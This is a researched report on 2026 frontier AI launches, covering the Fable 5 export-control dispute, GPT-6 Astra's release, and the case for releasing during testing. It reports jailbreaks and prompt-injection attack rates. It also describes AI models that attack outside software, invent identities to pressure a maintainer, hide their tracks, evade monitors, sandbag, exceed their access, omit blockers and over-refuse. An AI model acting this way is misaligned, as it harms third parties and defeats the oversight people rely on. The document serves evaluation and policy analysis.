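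It is doubtful that the government had this power. People who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the department had for years treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but he applied the order to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

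### Recklessness or a minor flaw

The government's public case was mostly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had contained a demand but no details.

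Both accounts could be largely true. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, but a company can decline to withdraw a model within 90 minutes and still be willing to repair it.

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. This would have been a very serious failure, but the account Fox Business published didn't name the five companies or include any test results. The government also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) notes in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had never raised it with the company.

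On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new launches.

Later that month, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code.

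Outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. The jailbreak she described was simple and did not unlock the abilities that set Mythos apart (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She argued that defenders need the kind of help Fable 5 had given. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

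Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument about what Amazon's technique exposed. It named the models it had compared, and Amazon and the government had both seen the report and could have disputed the comparison.

But the government had a better argument than the one about recklessness. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Someone who gets fully past the filters on Fable 5 gets Mythos 5, a more capable model than they would get by bypassing the filters on Opus 4.8. Amazon had not fully bypassed Fable 5's filters, but it had shown that a simple approach could defeat part of what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards, and officials could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker would manage.

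Anthropic also overstated its case. On 12 June it wrote that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. Three days earlier it had published AISI's finding that Fable 5 would answer offensive hacking questions and sometimes carry out several malicious steps. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, had publicly called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic may not have counted AISI's result because AISI had not completed a full attack, but it still looks more worrying than Amazon's.

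### The repair and the return

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, the case for an emergency order is weaker, because Kessler named CAISI when Congress asked who in his department assesses such risks.

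The 99% figure covers one technique, and in its account of the repair Anthropic did not say whether the new classifier also stops the approach AISI had been developing. Even with the covered technique, if one attempt in a hundred succeeded and the attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though the blocked requests would give Anthropic a good chance of noticing.

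Anthropic admitted that the new classifier it used to repair the flaw blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, and she was at least partly right. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 was also refusing basic questions about biology.

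On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

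In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic made commitments about future launches:

- When a model materially advances abilities that matter for national security, government testers will get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
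- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

Giving testers the safeguards as well as the model is an improvement, because the dispute was entirely about safeguards. But Anthropic set no minimum testing period and did not promise to wait for the results before launching. It is also unclear how binding these commitments are. Lutnick wrote in his June letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

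Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things, and probably high on the last, because it was so simple. The two sides in June in effect weighted these measures differently, so an agreed scale would help only if it also settled which score justifies taking a model offline.

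### What more testing would have caught

Amazon's researchers needed at most a few days to find the technique, so another week of testing by people like them would quite possibly have found it too. The scope of the testing was a bigger obstacle than time. Anthropic had given its outside testers tasks such as exploiting flaws and building ransomware, but Amazon's technique produced something closer to routine defensive work, so a tester who noticed it might not have counted it as a failure. Before launch, ALICE had reported that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently, which is roughly where Amazon found its gap.

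Anthropic and the government could have agreed beforehand on how much of this borderline help was acceptable. Anthropic says US officials helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and several sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 as the first test case for its new executive order.

More time would have been more valuable for AISI's work. Its testers were already changing their attack to try to complete long hacking tasks, and two or three more weeks would probably have shown whether they could. Anthropic would then have known before launch whether its filters could withstand a skilled team for as long as the company expected. Waiting would have delayed a very useful model by about as long as the public later went without it, nearly three weeks.

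### What withdrawal cost, and how far it worked

Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reported that developers found their automated work had stopped partway through, and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. British politicians complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access overnight. Subscribers missed ten of the fourteen days of use that Anthropic had included in their plans at no extra cost, though it offered a further period in July. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could use Opus 4.8 instead.

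The order also harmed security by taking Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to find and repair flaws in important software. Approved American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those overseas.

The release was technically easy to reverse. In less than five hours, Anthropic removed a model available to hundreds of millions of people, which was possible only because the weights had stayed on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Users kept anything they had learned from Fable 5 in its first three days, but Anthropic retained data for 30 days and could search those conversations for anyone else who had used Amazon's technique.

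The harder part was getting anyone to decide to withdraw the model. Anthropic thought Amazon's jailbreak too minor to justify a withdrawal and acted only under a legal order. It may well have been right, but it had just filed to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has strong reasons to judge any finding minor. In the system card, Anthropic had promised to update its defences quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak, but had not said what would make it take the model down.

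Anthropic could also have offered a milder measure. Fable 5 could already hand suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent all requests involving code there while it trained the new classifier. Programmers would have lost most of what they wanted from Fable 5 for two weeks, but everyone else could have kept using it. It is hard to say whether officials would have accepted this on the afternoon of 12 June, and 90 minutes was not much time to arrange it.

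## Staged launches and missing outside tests, August to December 2026

While Anthropic was recovering from the withdrawal of Fable 5, OpenAI delayed its next model because its models had attacked Hugging Face in late July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, hundreds of agents had coordinated through a hidden message board and worked to conceal the break-in. Fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve its evidence.

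The next model, GPT-6 Astra, played no part in the attack, but OpenAI paused some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a two-week halt to certain frontier training while the company better isolated its systems and expanded its monitoring. Smaller runs followed under stricter controls, but OpenAI held back a large run for a future version of Astra until 28 August.

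### A model rated Critical

OpenAI also delayed Astra because of what it could do. It is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

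The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file.

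OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards the company added during development. A model had to pass a new alignment test before staff could use it, then go through a period of restricted use before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and monitored all work in which the model used tools. The monitoring system could page a person, who could then stop the work. OpenAI paused any internal work that did not meet these rules.

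This gate was stricter than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, mainly because OpenAI designed the monitoring that followed it to interrupt damage, while Anthropic's monitoring in the spring had mostly found damage after it happened. But in its account of the gate, OpenAI does not say how long the restricted period lasted or what result would have kept the model from staff.

### From selected organisations to subscribers

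OpenAI released Astra to a limited number of organisations on 3 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's paying users were due to get it within days, along with a Pro version. Customers on the Enterprise plan needed an administrator to switch it on. Astra refused to write demonstration attacks for ordinary users. A small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to vetted security teams through a programme called Daybreak.

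OpenAI therefore staged the release of hacking abilities much more carefully than everything else. It kept the most dangerous abilities from the public while a few defenders tried them, which limited the harm a mistake could do. OpenAI could learn little from giving selected organisations access first, because ordinary subscribers got it a few days later. That is enough time to notice a crude failure, but not a rare one.

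OpenAI also announced its conclusion before it had all the evidence. On 1 September it wrote in a single post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that it was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming". Two days later, the system card described new rounds of automated attacks as done. OpenAI had already tested the safeguards extensively, so the last rounds may only have confirmed what it knew. But it is harder for a company to postpone a launch over a bad result when it has just told the public the model is coming soon.

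### What remained unsolved at launch

The most serious problem OpenAI disclosed was that Astra's written reasoning, which the company's monitors partly rely on, had become harder to monitor. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to try to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

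OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. It had no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in its reasoning, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring was meant to be a backup in case alignment training had failed in a way that tests didn't reveal, and a misaligned model would have a reason to evade it. OpenAI listed this as an open research problem when it released Astra, and accepted a 20% increase in computing costs to monitor the model.

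OpenAI also acknowledged two smaller gaps. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval during engineering work. In internal testing, OpenAI had also noticed its agents communicating with other agents working for the same user, but the card didn't measure this. The omission was concerning because agents had coordinated with each other in the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card for "dots", a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

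### Corrections to the system card

On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. It explained which tests it had built after Astra finished training, since Astra could not have learned to pass those during training. It added a warning that a model that shows no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere. It also rewrote a passage on models that reason about how their work will be graded, and removed a chart it found confusing.

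On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Astra still outscored Sol on the version for clinicians, 64.7 to 60.5. OpenAI also noted that day that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

None of these changes affected a capability threshold, and a dated log of corrections is good practice. But anyone who relied on the card in the first week read a less cautious account of the alignment tests than OpenAI later thought right. The health error took 19 days to correct. A similar mistake in a hacking or biology test could have led OpenAI to choose the wrong safeguards, and the public would have had the model for weeks by the time anyone found it.

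### An accident at AISI

Britain's AISI, which had tested many of these companies' models before launch, had an accident of its own in July. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 25 to 28 July. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was common practice for measuring the most a model could do.

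In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

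AISI accepted much of the blame. In some runs, its instructions had wrongly led the model to treat going outside the task as the only way to succeed. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. It also had no monitoring on the test itself, so its general security monitoring caught the problem only three days after it began. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, which also occurred in some runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly.

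AISI found this about seven weeks after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to partners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, too many to treat as an isolated event. AISI noted that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. That is true of the public version, Fable 5, but Anthropic's vetted partners also had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards.

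AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the accident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the end of September, after it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. Pausing was clearly right, but OpenAI and Anthropic launched five models in the meantime. Irregular, a private testing firm, also paused evaluations after one of OpenAI's models broke into a real website. The firm had accidentally connected its test environment to the internet, and OpenAI said the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

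### AISI's test of Astra

AISI still tested Astra before its release, using a safer method. Another AI model simulated everything Astra did outside its own reasoning, so no action could reach a real system. AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity test and watched whether it attacked software projects outside the task.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI counted only complete attacks, which typically involved writing the code and inventing people to submit it. Sol had completed one in 6.3% of runs. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite.

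| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a safety check had refused | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking planted targets when the assigned hacking task was nearly impossible | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended results in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
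| Completing a supply-chain attack on an outside project | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI planted two targets, both infrastructure close to the assigned task, while AISI's test gave the model a simulated internet of other people's software to interfere with. Astra may have learned to stay away from the first kind of target but not the second. It is also better at hacking than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have abandoned. A reader with only OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in general.

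In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Astra also often asked permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the reply.

AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Later research weakens that caveat. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the July accident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies'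 models gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model seems to recognise the simulation.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) came out on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had described outside testers' findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. A customer who read only the announcement would have seen Astra described as OpenAI's most aligned model without seeing the evidence against that description.

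### Models that AISI did not get

By the time AISI published its Astra results, it had lost access to other new models. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 by early September, but only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first Anthropic model released without AISI's pre-release tests.

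An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's reason: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report, but Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

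The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before that report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request also affected these models.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | AISI test before launch | Results AISI had published by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Supply-chain attacks in simulation, and hacking ability |
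| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By 9 September, to US organisations | Reportedly none | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly none | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none | None found |

The government's reason makes some sense for Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws in important software, the country that has it first can repair its own systems first. The argument is much weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two smaller OpenAI models, which were already on sale to anyone in Britain, including AISI. The request only denied AISI the early access and unfiltered versions that make its tests useful. Letting American testers go first would also have done less damage if the public could have read their results, but the US testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

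The administration reversed its request in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and the Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days before AISI regained access, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models the gap was at least a month, because the company had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests by 9 September.

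AISI may have tested the missing models since then, but the list of posts on its website in late November included none on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. Its next hacking results, on 1 December, covered only OpenAI's models, and AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future.

Because AISI can't compel companies to share models, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on early access and to help build a market of certified private testers. More testers would help, but private testers also need the companies' permission, and an American testing firm would be just as exposed to a request from the White House.

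### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe and rated the risk from misalignment as of July "low". METR assessed this argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

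Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. If a model had such misalignment throughout its behaviour, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe. METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on the claim about covert abilities, which is the part most likely to become false as models improve. Anthropic itself listed the possibility that these abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

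METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing how to evade a monitor helps anyone who wants to do so. But leaving them out gave readers of the public version too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

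The review came too late to affect the autumn launches. It assessed the situation in July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by the time METR published it. Customers can learn little about the next model from a finding that models are safe because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

### Gray Swan's attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, measured the narrower risk of indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them, for example by sending out private data. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in the year. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against a version of Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against Sol, which was already on the market.

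Astra was clearly an improvement, but a smaller one than OpenAI's own tests implied. In those tests, the failure rate on similar attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan's figures imply that the chance of success on a single attempt fell only about three- or fourfold, if the attempts were independent. A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and then tested it with attacks from the same project. Gray Swan's attacks were a fairer test in this respect, but they were several months old, and new attacks designed for Astra might have succeeded more often.

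For a company deciding whether to let Astra read its email, 8.5% is still high. The figure is an average over difficult, hand-picked attacks, so ordinary users should expect far fewer failures. However, an attacker can try more than 15 times.

### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Customers who use the models in other products may not benefit from those instructions.

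Monitoring became harder again with the new Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had called this an open research problem in September. Two months later, it still hadn't solved the problem for the previous model when it released the new one, on which the problem was somewhat worse.

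Hacking ability had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that with their safeguards off, both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. Unlike the network that Mythos Preview had beaten in the spring, this one had strong defences, and AISI had not planted a way in. The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical, although AISI published it about three months after the launch.

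### Doubts among the companies' own staff

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) says both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

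The report describes employees' opinions, and outsiders can't check the test results behind them. But it fits what the companies had already published. OpenAI had seen its agents attack another company and its monitors become less reliable, and Anthropic had said in August that it did not plan to release its stronger Model 2. Employees who build these systems also have good reasons to want them released, including the value of their shares, so their doubts are more credible.

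OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. It also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its own experience using Mythos Preview internally supports this.

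## When releasing during testing can be defended

A developer can't postpone all use of a model until every test is finished, because testing has no natural end and even an unreleased model has users inside the company. The developer has to decide who may use the model while a particular test is running, and what to do if the result is bad.

### The case for going ahead

Some evidence about a model's safety comes only from use. Anthropic's day of checks on Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared during weeks of real work, and running the same checks for longer would probably not have helped. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives general reasons to expect such gaps. A released model encounters software, organisations and attackers that no laboratory reproduces, and people keep finding ways to get more out of it, such as new tools and better prompts. The EU's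 AI Act partly reflects this by requiring companies to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents after the systems go on sale. As Gasser et al. (2026) note in *AI's Measurement Trap*, this requirement reflects a recognition that initial checks can't establish whether a system stays safe.

Testing the released model also avoids the risk that outside testers assess a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change that much during a testing window as long as 20 business days.

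Early access can also improve security, which was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos Preview to the maintainers of important software first.

If something goes wrong, a company that hosts its own model can act quickly. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in less than five hours. Such a company can also take milder steps than switching the model off. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, and forbidding a type of use.

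Finally, delaying a release also delays its benefits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying a chatbot by two weeks will rarely cause a death, but small benefits add up across hundreds of millions of users. Amodei still argues for slower development, and he gives a useful test for any delay, which is to ask what people would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By the same reasoning, three more weeks are much more useful when a team is in the middle of attacking a model's safeguards than when nobody is testing anything.

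### The case for waiting

Provisional access tends to become permanent. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up scientific claims, after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many products rely on. Programmers now build on a new model from its first day. Tests therefore have less influence after a launch, because a result bad enough to delay the launch by a week may not seem bad enough to justify breaking thousands of customers' software.

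Competition often determines when a company releases a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. If one company is allowed to launch with two weeks of testing left, a rival can launch with three. Each company also judges its own evidence when it has a lot to gain from launching. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this objection to Amodei's essay because Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

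Learning from a model's use depends on someone noticing what goes wrong. Gasser et al. ask what institutions should do when models can understand and predict how they are monitored. OpenAI already had a version of this problem with GPT-6 Astra.

For downloadable weights, the argument for going ahead fails completely, because a bad result arrives too late to be of much use.

The most basic objection is that a test can inform a release decision only if some possible result would change it. AISI was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards on launch day, but Anthropic had not said what finding would make it take the model down. AISI's work could still help Anthropic improve the filters, but it had no defined part in deciding whether the public should have the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues find the same problem across the industry, where outside evaluators can examine models and give warnings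 but can't block deployment.

Releasing a model during testing is easiest to defend when its failures are minor, quickly noticed and repairable, such as rude answers or faulty code. Waiting is better when the first failure could do enormous harm, or when nobody would notice it.

### How much harm a short overlap adds

A simple sum shows why the number of users matters. Suppose a company releases a model while a test is pending, and withdraws it at once if the result is bad. The extra expected harm from not waiting is

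p × N × d × r

where p is the chance that the test shows a serious flaw, N is the number of users, d is the number of days until the result, and r is the expected number of serious harms per user per day if the model is flawed.

Take p as 5%, d as 14 days, and r as 1 in 100 million. These figures are only illustrative.

| Who has the model | Days until the result | Extra expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|
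| 1,000 partners | 14 | 0.000007 |
| 100 million users | 14 | 0.7 |
| 100 million users | 90 | 4.5 |

At these rates, public use causes as much expected harm in 12 seconds as the partners' use does in two weeks. The 0.7 is also an average of a 95% chance of no extra harm and a 5% chance of about 14 serious harms.

The benefits of early release also grow with users and days. If a day's use by one person is worth b, waiting forgoes N × d × b. N and d cancel out when the two totals are compared, so early release is better whenever b is greater than p × r. With these figures, that means accepting one serious harm for every 2 billion days of use. For many kinds of harm, the benefits would justify this, even in a public release. A small first stage is still valuable, because a company can choose partners who gain a lot from the model and can learn from their experience before it exposes anyone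 else.

The rate of harm differs between groups, though. Even if 5,000 staff had used Mythos Preview every day for six weeks, the few dozen significant incidents Anthropic recorded would amount to roughly one for every 6,000 person-days of use. Most of those incidents were much milder than the "serious harms" in the calculation. But a small group can still be risky if its members give the model access to important systems.

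The calculation also depends on the company getting its result on time and understanding it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the company didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

The larger problem is that the calculation spreads harm evenly over users, while some dangers come from very few people. Suppose one person in 10 million wants to build a weapon and could do it with the model's help. A random group of 1,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, while 100 million people would include about ten. Halving the wait from 14 days to 7 would hardly help, because such a person might get what they need from the model in one afternoon.

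The risk of theft depends more on the company's security than on its number of users. A theft still matters after the company withdraws the model, because the thief keeps a copy.

The risk of a single catastrophe needs a much stricter standard than average harm does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety requirement in which the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million. Spread evenly over the year, that allows a probability of about 1 in 260 million for a 14-day period. If there is a 5% chance that the model is flawed, the chance of a flawed model causing such an event in those two weeks would have to be below about 1 in 13 million. No developer could show this just by running the model many times. It would also need evidence that the model lacks an ability needed to cause such an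 event, for example, or safeguards that hold even if the model has that ability.

Weighing the benefits to users against the likely harm is a fair guide when the harms are ordinary. For weapons, theft and loss of control, a company should rule out the danger before it considers those benefits.

### What others have proposed

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to plan how they would withdraw a model before they launch it. A company would decide what evidence triggers a restriction, who has the authority to impose it, and what customers will use instead. It could keep the service running for approved customers who need it for safety, such as emergency services, while cutting off everyone else. Anthropic had a fallback ready for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 could take over suspicious requests, but it had not published what would trigger a restriction. Stelling and colleagues found the same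 gap in another company's framework. That company promised to pause development "when necessary" and to remove a model from the market as a last resort, but it didn't say precisely what would lead to either.

Another proposal would require the developer to write a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues describe as its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent party normally reviews the case, and the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. This would suit a release during testing, because the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough without the missing result. Anthropic followed this logic for biology when it released Opus 4, assuming the worse result and relying on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues would also limit how long a safety case applies. In their example, the developer allows for a year of improvements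 in prompting and tools, and must write a new case once the model has gained more than that.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work in other industries, and that critics think they can give false assurance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) judged that nobody could yet write a complete one covering every risk from a frontier model. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* still described the debate as young and looked to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power for better methods. A developer can more realistically write a safety case for a single danger.

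In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that an auditor's conclusion should expire automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true. For example, a finding about a model without web access would expire when the developer gave the model that access. Permission to release a model could likewise expire if a promised test result did not arrive.

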